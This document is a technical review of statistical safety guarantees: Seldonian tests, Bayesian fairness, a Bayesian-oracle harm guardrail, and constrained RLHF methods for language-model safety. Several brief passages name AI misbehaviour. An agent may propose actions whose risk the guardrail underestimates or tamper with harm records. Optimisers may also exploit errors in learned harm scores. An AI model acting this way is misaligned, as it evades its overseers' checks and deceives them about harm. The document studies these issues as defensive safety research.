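A developer can also leave training as it is and test the result. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series. The user states a limit on undesirable behaviour and the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. The algorithm then works as follows:

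1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The test does not depend on how step 2 produced the candidate, so it catches solver error as well as sampling error. It works equally well for a model drawn from a posterior.

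Its cost is the amount of data it needs. One of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use is Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes, the probability that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same holds in the other direction. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the bank wants 95% confidence that the men's approval rate exceeds the women's by at most 5 points. It can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each group, which gives

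$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043 .$$

The men's true approval rate could be 4.3 points above the measured one and the women's 4.3 points below, so the margin on the difference is about 8.6 points. A model with a measured gap of zero would fail. To pass, a model's measured approval rate would have to be at least 3.6 points higher for women than for men. If the limit applied in both directions, no model could pass. A measured gap of zero would pass the one-sided test with about 3,000 people per group, and a measured gap of 3 points would need about 18,400 per group.

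A single Hoeffding-type bound on the difference reduces the margin to 5.5 points. A test based on the normal approximation reduces it to about 2.9 points if both approval rates are near 20%, but the 95% confidence level is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such reasonable but false assumptions.

Thomas and colleagues tested Seldonian algorithms on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting grades at university from nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, an online introduction to the method. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 with approximately 95% probability, and they never returned "no solution found". In a second task, predicting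 whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, the researchers imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian classifier satisfied all five.

Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing rule had to avoid causing more low blood sugar than the current rule did. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that caused more, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improved rules with one to five months of data. This requirement is easier to meet than an absolute limit, because the algorithm can always keep the current rule.

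The guarantee limits the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, and "no solution found" counts as a success. It does not limit the proportion of returned models that are unacceptable. If every candidate is unfair, for example, the algorithm may still return one for up to 5% of datasets, and every model it returns will be unfair.

A developer who gets "no solution found" may also be tempted to adjust the model and use the same test data again. Each attempt gives an unfair model another chance to pass by luck. Planning for 20 attempts with a joint confidence of 95% raises the margin from 8.6 to 11.6 points. This increase is manageable, but only if the developer decides on the number of attempts in advance.

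### What a posterior adds

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their samplers enforce constraints only on the training set. They calculate each sampled model's fairness measure from the training examples, so the measure is subject to sampling error. If a model approves 15 of 100 women in the data, its approval rate in the population is uncertain by about 3.6 percentage points (one standard error). Drawing 1,000 models does not reduce this uncertainty, because the sampler evaluates all of them on the same 100 women. The posterior does not account for it either, because it represents uncertainty about the model's parameters, not about who will apply.

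A posterior is more useful when fairness depends on facts that the bank does not know. Liu and colleagues use the term "Bayesian fairness" for imposing fairness constraints on Bayesian inference, citing among others a 2019 paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues. The term can also cover judging a decision rule's fairness under uncertainty about the true model of the world. Equalised odds, for example, depends on which applicants would repay a loan. Suppose two hypotheses about repayment fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%. The bank's rule has the same true positive rate for men and women under the first hypothesis, but the rates differ by 20 points under the second. A developer who keeps only the more probable hypothesis will conclude that the rule is fair. The full posterior gives an expected gap of 6 points and a 30% chance of a gap of 20. This uncertainty is about the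 world, since the bank's rule is fixed, whereas in constrained sampling the model itself is random.

Bayesian averaging may also make models fairer without any constraint. In *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023) tested individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, by searching for pairs of similar people whose predictions differed as much as possible. On the Adult dataset and its newer replacements, these differences were usually much smaller for Bayesian networks than for ordinary ones. Averaging 50 draws from the posterior rather than using one halved the difference, while averaging separately trained ordinary networks barely helped.

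This is only a tendency. Any flattening of the predictions improves the score on this measure, so a model that gave everyone the same probability would score perfectly. Doherty and colleagues themselves suggest that Bayesian methods help by making predictions less sensitive to the inputs.

A posterior is also reliable only if its model is roughly right. Suppose 40% of younger women and 80% of older women repay their loans, but the bank's model assumes one rate for all women. With 10,000 women in the data, half of them younger, the posterior puts the rate between 59% and 61% with 95% probability. This is accurate for the women in the data as a whole but wrong for both age groups. If 90% of next year's female applicants are younger, only 44% of them will repay. More data from the original population would narrow the posterior without moving it closer to 44%.

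### When the population changes

The guarantees so far apply to people from the population that supplied the data:

| Guarantee | Solver error | Sample to population | Changed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual learning bound | assumes near-perfect training | yes | no |
| Multipliers from a second dataset | assumes near-perfect training | yes, for models of any size | no |
| Seldonian test | yes | yes | no |
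| Convergence theorems for Langevin samplers | yes | no | no |

The gap between men's and women's approval rates cannot change much if the population changes only slightly. If at most 1% of the men and 1% of the women are replaced by different people, each approval rate moves by at most 1 percentage point and the gap by at most 2. A bank that expects changes of this size could tighten its limit on the gap by 2 percentage points, but the old data do not show how much the population will change.

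The bank can repeat the Seldonian test on recent applicants, as long as it collects enough of them before the population changes again. It can measure demographic parity immediately, because that depends only on the model's decisions. Equalised odds is harder to measure because it also depends on who repays, which the bank learns much later and only for the applicants it approved.

### Bounding harm with the more probable hypotheses

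Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guarantee that can cover changing data. They want to block an AI system's action when it is too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown, but each hypothesis about the world implies a value for it, so they propose relying on the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible.

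Suppose three hypotheses remain after the system has seen some data:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability (%) | Probability of harm (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |

The posterior average is the sum of the products, 6.4%. It would badly understate the risk if hypothesis 2 or 3 were true.

Bengio and colleagues first consider independent observations from a fixed population. They choose the hypothesis with the largest product and use its probability of harm as the bound. Here that is hypothesis 2, so the bound is 50%, which would still be too low if hypothesis 3 were true. They prove that the bound is valid once there is enough data, because the posterior then favours the true hypothesis over all the others, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

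Their second bound does not require independent observations. It is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in a set. The set includes each hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of itself and every more probable hypothesis. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains hypothesis 1 and hypothesis 2, whose 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, but not hypothesis 3. The bound is again 50%.

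If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the probability that the true hypothesis is ever dropped is at most $\delta$. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability does not rise over time on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price on which nobody can expect to make a profit.

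A high confidence level makes the bound very conservative. If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of 10%, then 95% confidence would require $\alpha$ to be below 0.005. The set would then include hypothesis 3, so the bound would be 100% and the system would block an action whose average risk is 6.4%.

In this second version, each hypothesis predicts the whole sequence of observations, so it can include a change in the population. But the true hypothesis, including any such change, must be on the list with a prior probability above zero. If the population changes in a way that none of the developer's hypotheses includes, the guarantee no longer applies. Requiring the true hypothesis to be on the list is a much stronger assumption than those of the Seldonian test, which needs no model of the world but covers only a fixed population.

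Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The rewards depend on one of 1,024 possible vectors, all equally probable at the start, so 95% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, preventing most explosions but also most rewards, and with $\alpha$ near one, explosions were frequent. In between, the bound performed about as well as the simple posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound, except where explosions matter far more than rewards.

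It also shows that a limit for each action can be misleading. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 actions is about 93%.

The theorems assume exact posterior probabilities, which nobody can calculate for a realistic set of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate these probabilities, which reintroduces solver error. They list the effect of such errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

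An agent might also tamper with the records from which the system learns about harm. As long as the records are accurate, a hypothesis that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, and the system keeps both if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the system can then block the first attempt.

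## Safety constraints on the outputs of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and a computer can draw a reply in seconds, so sampling from this reference distribution doesn't require a Langevin chain. The hard part is changing the distribution so that replies are more helpful and less often harmful, either by retraining the model or by choosing among its replies.

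### Fine-tuning for reward is tilting

Developers often retrain language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. The reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Fine-tuning then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average score of its replies.

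Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the score alone has a bad optimum. The best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward model were perfect. RLHF therefore subtracts a charge for departing from the base model $\pi_0$. For each prompt, it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

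where $\beta$ sets how much reward must justify a given departure. Rearranging this as in the general derivation of the tilt gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} .$$

The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, a tilted version of the base model. If two replies are equally likely under the base model and one scores 1 point higher, the better one has a probability of 88% under $\pi^*$ for $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.995% for $\beta = 0.1$.

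Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Fine-tuning is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those a network can represent. Methods that select among replies without changing the weights correspond to sampling from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states, not just single replies.

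This view separates two ways to fail. A developer can choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one and approximate it badly.

### Adding a cap on expected harm

Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and let the average of $c$ be at most $\epsilon$. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \epsilon\big) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \lambda\epsilon .$$

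This is the RLHF objective again, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward and a constant added. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi_\lambda(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_0(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove this for bounded scores in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). If the reward-tuned model already meets the cap, $\lambda$ is zero.

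Suppose that all replies earn the same reward, that 10% of the base model's replies are unsafe, and that the cap is 1%. The odds of an unsafe reply must fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so the tilt divides them by 11 and $\lambda = \beta \ln 11 \approx 2.4\beta$. The divergence from the base model is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.10} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.90} \approx 0.07 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Removing every unsafe reply would cost 0.105 nats. Safety is cheap in this sense when most replies are already safe, because the safe ones only have to become slightly more likely.

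Safe and unsafe replies rarely earn equal rewards, though. Suppose that unsafe replies score 1 point higher because they answer questions that safe replies leave unanswered, and that $\beta = 0.5$. Fine-tuning without the cap would then raise the unsafe share from 10% to 45%. Meeting the 1% cap requires a multiplier of about 2.2, of which 1 cancels the advantage in reward and 1.2 lowers the odds of an unsafe reply from their original level to the cap.

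### Training with an adaptive multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this constrained problem into RLHF. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels fix the cost model's zero point, so a positive cost marks a reply as unsafe and a negative cost marks it as safe.

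They first wrote down a per-draw constraint requiring every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between improving the language model on $r - \lambda c$ and moving $\lambda$ up or down with the average cost. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes, the method also uses a KL term to keep the model near its starting point.

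Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model also became more helpful. The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement, because each round also used newly collected comparisons, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies and added these to the training set. Alpaca-7B was also unusually unsafe to begin with, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the method would help current models.

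A second experiment better isolates the effect of the adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, and used GPT-4 to compare them with the original model. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

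In theory, training with the right fixed weight has the same optimum as the adaptive method, so either the best weight lay between those tested, or changing the weight during training helped the network reach a better model, as it apparently did in Chamon and colleagues' experiment on image classifiers. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but in either case the adaptive method avoided a search that took seven training runs.

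### Computing the multiplier before training

For language models the multiplier can be known before training starts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, start from the dual function, which in the notation above is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x)}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda\epsilon .$$

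The function $D$ is convex in $\lambda$ and contains only averages over the base model's replies. A developer can therefore draw replies once, score them, and find the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$ without retraining.

The calculation reweights the sample. If 13 of 128 equally rewarded replies are unsafe, giving each unsafe reply a weight of 1/11 reduces the unsafe share to $(13/11)/(13/11+115)$, or 1.0%. The same scores can be reused for any other cap on that share.

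Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 replies each. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B once for each of eight required improvements in the average safety score, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies with a supervised loss that has the same optimum as RLHF. The reweighted sample predicted the trained models' safety well, and the models nearly met their constraints. Because the same safety model supplied the training signal and measured the result, the experiment tests the optimisation, not whether the replies were really safer. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, their models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than models trained with the other methods tested.

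The number of replies per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimated multiplier stabilised after about 600 prompts, but with fewer than 100 replies per prompt it was too large under strict constraints, probably because safe replies to some prompts are rare. If 99% of the replies to a prompt are unsafe, a sample of 128 contains about one safe reply, and sometimes none. With none, no reweighting can make that prompt look safe.

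Huang and colleagues also tested a version without reward or safety models. It trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, and infers a reply's score on each from how much more likely the training made that reply. This version did slightly worse, mainly because the inferred scores were inaccurate.

Later work again updates the multiplier during training and tries to prove that this works. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) first trains a model for reward with ordinary DPO, then uses that model to provide reward information in the constrained stage. It bounds both the loss in performance and the constraint violation, but leaves to future work the case where a network with limited parameters represents the distribution, because the problem may then be non-convex. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a model to translate questions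 into database queries, covers that case with a duality gap that depends mainly on how well the network can represent arbitrary distributions. This dependence corresponds to the term $M\nu$ in the bound for classifiers.

Neither result rules out a final model that violates a constraint the sequence of models meets on average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) calls it an open question how to design language-model updates whose last iterate provably converges. It uses optimistic updates, a family that includes the damping described earlier.

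### Fixing a share across many texts

Some requirements apply only to a distribution of texts, such as the requirement that half of the generated biographies be about women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa et al., 2020) addresses such requirements. The developer lists features of a text, such as "about a woman", and the average that each should have. The target is the distribution closest to the base model that has those averages. It is again a tilt, proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\lambda$ has one entry for each.

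*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on biographies. Every new biography should be about a scientist, and half should be about women. If the base model wrote about women 20% of the time, reaching 50% would mean multiplying the odds by 4, so $\lambda = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the KL divergence from the base model would be 0.22 nats. When a requirement on every text, such as the one about scientists, is combined with a share such as 50%, the method approximates both with the same exponential tilt. This can make biographies of non-scientists as rare as the developer likes, but never impossible.

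Khalifa and colleagues find the multipliers by reweighting a sample from the base model and adjusting $\lambda$ until the weighted averages match the targets. Four years later, Huang and colleagues used essentially the same idea for safety. After finding the multipliers, Khalifa and colleagues train a network to approximate the target distribution. RLHF minimises the divergence of the network from the target, whereas their method minimises the divergence of the target from the network. It therefore penalises the network heavily for leaving out texts that the target contains. Korbak and colleagues report that the two approaches give comparable results, and infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution and not because it maximises a reward.

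### Sampling the constrained replies at run time

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and select replies as users request them. If every reply must meet a requirement, such as containing no curse words, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to replies that meet it. Korbak and colleagues' formula for this target mistakenly swaps the 0 and the 1. The developer can sample from the target exactly by drawing replies from the base model until one contains no curse words.

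A cap on the average requires a softer selection. A chatbot writes one token at a time, each a word or part of one, and adjusting each token's probability separately is inexact. Chittepu and colleagues explain that the right probability for the next token depends on every way the reply could continue, and there are too many continuations to add up.

Suppose the base model opens 20% of its replies with "Sure" and 80% with "Sorry". Half of the "Sure" replies are unsafe and all of the "Sorry" replies are safe, so 10% are unsafe overall. To reduce this to 1%, the sampler must give each unsafe reply a weight of 1/11 and each safe reply a weight of 1. A reply that begins with "Sure" then has an expected weight of $0.5 + 0.5/11 = 0.545$, against 1 for "Sorry". The correct sampler therefore opens with "Sure" 12% of the time, and 8.3% of those replies are unsafe. Calculating these numbers requires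 knowing how replies that begin with "Sure" tend to end, which a filter cannot determine from that word alone.

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the calculation with many partial replies. With 1,000 of them, about 200 begin with "Sure" and 800 with "Sorry". The sampler estimates each one's expected weight and draws 1,000 new copies in proportion, which gives 120 that begin with "Sure" and 880 with "Sorry". After the base model completes them, 60 are unsafe. The sampler then divides each reply's final weight by the estimate it has already used, so an unsafe reply counts for $(1/11)/0.545 = 0.17$ and a safe "Sure" reply for 1.83. The unsafe replies have a total weight of 10 out of 1,000, which is the required 1%. If the early estimates are wrong, the final weights still correct for them, but a few replies may then have most of the total weight, in which case the sampler needs more copies.

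Best-of-$n$ is simpler and more common. It draws $n$ complete replies and returns the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues find $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts, as Huang and colleagues do, and use $r - \lambda c$ as the score. They report that best-of-$n$ outperformed the other run-time methods they tested and did nearly as well as fine-tuned models.

They also present this as a solution to the problem with a cap on expected harm. That claim is too strong, because their multiplier is correct for the tilted distribution $\pi_\lambda$, whereas best-of-$n$ samples from a different one. Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's replies are unsafe, that these score 0.5 points higher than the rest, and that $\beta = 0.5$. The reward-tilted model would be unsafe 0.27% of the time, which is below a cap of 1%, so the multiplier is zero. But best-of-100 returns an unsafe reply whenever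 the hundred samples include one, which happens 9.5% of the time.

The two distributions are closer when $n$ matches the strength of the tilt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under assumptions about how the model generates text, best-of-$n$ comes close to the optimal distribution with a KL divergence of $\Delta$ when $n = e^{\Delta}$. In the example, the tilt has a divergence of about 0.001 nats, so the matching $n$ is about 1, not 100. A developer who wants a larger $n$ has to measure the unsafe rate of the replies that best-of-$n$ returns.

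### Limiting how much likelier any output can become

Best-of-$n$ does give one guarantee that needs no harm score. Let $H$ be any set of harmful outputs. The method can return a member of $H$ only if it drew one, so

$$P(\text{output in } H) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one of the } n \text{ draws in } H) \;\le\; n\,\pi_0(H) .$$

If the base model produces a certain kind of harm once in a million replies, best-of-100 produces it at most once in 10,000, even if those replies score highest.

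Jessica Taylor's quantilisers are designed to provide this kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, explains the motivation with the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market. Such a system may do so even if it causes a crash, because its objective does not include everything its operators care about. A quantiliser instead draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by score. Its probability of harm is the base probability of outputs that are both harmful and in the top fraction, divided by $q$, so it is at most $\pi_0(H)/q$. With $q = 1/100$, the limit is the same as for best-of-100.

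A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare disasters than quantilisation does. The quantiliser with $q = 1/100$ has a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from its base. A model constrained only by a limit of 4.6 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 38%. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changes, whereas quantilisation caps that factor for every output.

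The bound is useful only if the base model rarely produces harmful outputs. If 10% of its outputs are harmful, the bound for best-of-100 is 1,000%, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 100%. The base rate also has to be known for the prompts in question. Showing with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million takes about three million replies, none of them harmful.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If each reply has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 uses can be as high as 63%. The guarantee weakens further when an agent uses best-of-100 to select each step of a plan. A harmful three-step plan can then become up to $100^3$, or a million, times likelier. If each harmful step has a base probability of 1% and scores highest, the plan's probability rises from one in a million to about 25%. Selecting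 once among whole plans would keep the limit at a factor of 100.

The quantiliser also loses performance when the best outputs are rare, because it gives them up. The essay *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilising beats imitating the base distribution when some fairly common actions do much better than average. If there are no such actions, imitation is the better choice.

### An average over prompts can hide an unsafe one

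Safe RLHF and its successors constrain safety on average over both prompts and replies. A 1% cap on unsafe replies therefore allows one prompt in a hundred to get an unsafe reply every time.

Even the optimal model under a cap on the average rate of unsafe answers can remain dangerous on particular prompts. Suppose the base model answers one prompt in a hundred unsafely 99% of the time and the others 0.01% of the time, with equal rewards. The average is just under 1%, so under a 1% cap the multiplier is zero and the model stays the same. Tightening the cap to 0.1% divides the odds of an unsafe answer by about 900 for every prompt, but the dangerous prompt still gets an unsafe answer about one time in ten. An average over prompts also assumes that users behave like the training data, but someone who finds the dangerous prompt can send it repeatedly.

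A per-prompt constraint limits the unsafe rate for each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own multiplier. Lowering the dangerous prompt's unsafe rate from 99% to 1% takes a multiplier of $9.2\beta$ and a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the original model on that prompt. Averaged over all hundred prompts, the divergence is only 0.045 nats, less than it took to lower a uniform 10% rate to 1%. A per-prompt constraint therefore doesn't necessarily require a large average change to the model, but it is harder to enforce, because a developer cannot calculate multipliers for prompts nobody has sent yet.

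Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, identify a further problem in methods that average a cost instead of a 0-or-1 label. Very safe replies can offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". For example, a reply with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second reply is unsafe. Opposite fairness gaps similarly cancelled out in the signed averages of the Bayesian samplers.

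Their method, RePO, requires every reply to have a cost of at most zero. It counts the cost of a safe reply as zero, so that it cannot offset anything, and adds the average of the remaining costs to the objective with a weight that only ever rises, up to a maximum. They report:

| Base model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
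| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama3.2-3B | supervised only | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

In the Safe RLHF version of Llama, safe replies offset unsafe ones in the average cost, which is well below zero even though 23% of the replies are unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO more than halves that share and slightly raises the helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowers.

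RePO's advantage may not come entirely from constraining every reply. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, so some of the gain may come from enforcing safety more strongly overall. On Alpaca-7B the average costs are similar, but Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF model released by Dai and colleagues instead of training one under the same conditions as RePO. Even with the constraint on every reply, 4% to 9% of RePO's replies still violate it, as expected with a finite penalty weight.

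### Errors in the harm score

GPT-4 rated 28% of the replies from RePO's Alpaca model unsafe, while the cost model rated 4% unsafe. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, but the cost model that produced the lower figure was also used to train the Alpaca model. When an optimiser meets a limit on a learned score, the true rate of unsafe replies can be higher than the score indicates.

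Dai and colleagues found that their cost models correctly classified 95.62% of replies as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The people who supplied the labels agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time, so a claim that 1% of replies are unsafe depends heavily on who judges them.

Raising the multiplier on a constraint cannot remove harm that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe replies and never flags a safe one. If 10% of the base model's replies are unsafe, the unsafe replies that it misses make up 1% of all replies. If all replies earn equal rewards, capping detected harm at 0.1% of replies reduces the total unsafe share to 1.2%. The missed replies become slightly more common as the caught ones disappear, so a cap of zero still leaves 1.1%. If the missed replies earn higher rewards than safe ones, fine-tuning raises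 their share further.

Huang and colleagues prove that the violation of the true constraint grows at most in proportion to the error of the learned safety score. They measure this error on the base model's replies, using differences between replies to the same prompt. Preference data alone contain only such differences, so they require an improvement over the base model rather than an absolute level of safety. A strongly tilted model writes replies that the base model rarely writes, and the score's errors on those replies hardly affect its average error on the base model. If one reply in 10,000 is unsafe but gets an excellent score, the score looks almost perfect on the base model, yet best-of-100 can return such a reply up to 1% of the time.

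The KL term in RLHF offers limited protection against errors in the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same divergence, an explicit KL penalty yields more reward than early stopping according to the reward model, but no more true reward. A more direct remedy is to test the finished model on fresh human labels. Chittepu and colleagues mention an earlier method, HC-RLHF, that uses the Seldonian framework to replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The guarantee accounts for sampling error but still depends on the test labels being correct.

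## What is gained and lost by sampling rather than optimising

No published experiment appears to compare constrained sampling with constrained optimisation on the same task and under the same requirement, and comparing results across papers would be misleading. On Adult, for example, the sampler of Chamon and colleagues and the two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues were about equally accurate, but they used different models and limited different quantities. The *Randomized Midpoint Method for Log-Concave Sampling under Constraints* (2024) tests four samplers on Adult with a fairness limit on every draw, but compares them only with each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy in one experiment to the task rather than to their sampler, which is plausible, but they could have checked this by running an optimiser under the same constraint.

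Two experiments come close to comparing sampling with optimisation under a constraint. Hadou and colleagues tested a primal-dual diffusion sampler on a wireless problem, but one baseline was a network trained to imitate a primal-dual optimiser's solutions, not the optimiser itself. The sampler's mean data rate was 13% higher than this network's, but it gave the user at the 1st percentile a rate of only 0.42, below the required 0.6. The network gave that user 0.67. Doherty and colleagues compared sampled networks with optimised ones directly, but without any constraint. Even a single network drawn from the posterior treated similar people more alike than an average of optimised networks did.

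Without a head-to-head test, one can still compare what each approach provides:

| | Constrained optimisation | Sampling models |
|---|---|---|
| Result | one model, or a mixture of a few | as many models as the developer keeps |
| Guarantee | near-optimal loss, and small violations under stronger assumptions | the closest distribution to the posterior that meets the limits, if the chain mixes |
| Uncertainty about parameters | no estimate | the spread of the draws |
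| Computing cost | from a few per cent extra to several times ordinary training | small for a logistic regression, enormous for an accurate network posterior |
| Settings | level, step sizes, damping | level, step sizes, prior, temperature, length of run |
| Audit | test one model | test the model in use, or many draws |

The audit is harder if the developer keeps drawing new models. An auditor who tests 50 independent draws and finds no violation can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of the models violate the limit. Lowering that figure to 1% takes 299 draws. The bank must also record which model decided each case, or nobody can reproduce a decision. If the bank draws one model and keeps it, the audit is the same as for an optimised model.

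### Where the two approaches meet

The temperature $\beta$ connects sampling and optimisation. Let $f$ be the training loss and $\pi_0$ the prior, and look for the distribution that solves

$$\min_\mu\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\mu[g] \le \epsilon .$$

The solution is again a tilted distribution,

$$\mu(\theta) \propto \pi_0(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{f(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta)}{\beta}\right).$$

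At temperature $\beta = 1$, the distribution is the constrained posterior from the earlier sections. Halving the temperature has the same effect on the loss term as counting every training example twice. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the models with the smallest penalised loss, $f + \lambda g$, the models that constrained training is meant to find.

The lender's three models show what this limit can look like. Their error rates are 10%, 16% and 20%, and their approval gaps 10, 5 and 0 points. Suppose the prior treats them equally, $f$ is the error rate, and the average gap may be at most 5 points. The average is exactly 5 when A and C are equally likely, which happens at $\lambda = 1$ whatever the temperature. The penalised losses are then 20, 21 and 20, and the sampler draws the models in these proportions:

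| Temperature | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 15.31 |
| 1 | 42.2 | 15.5 | 42.2 | 15.16 |
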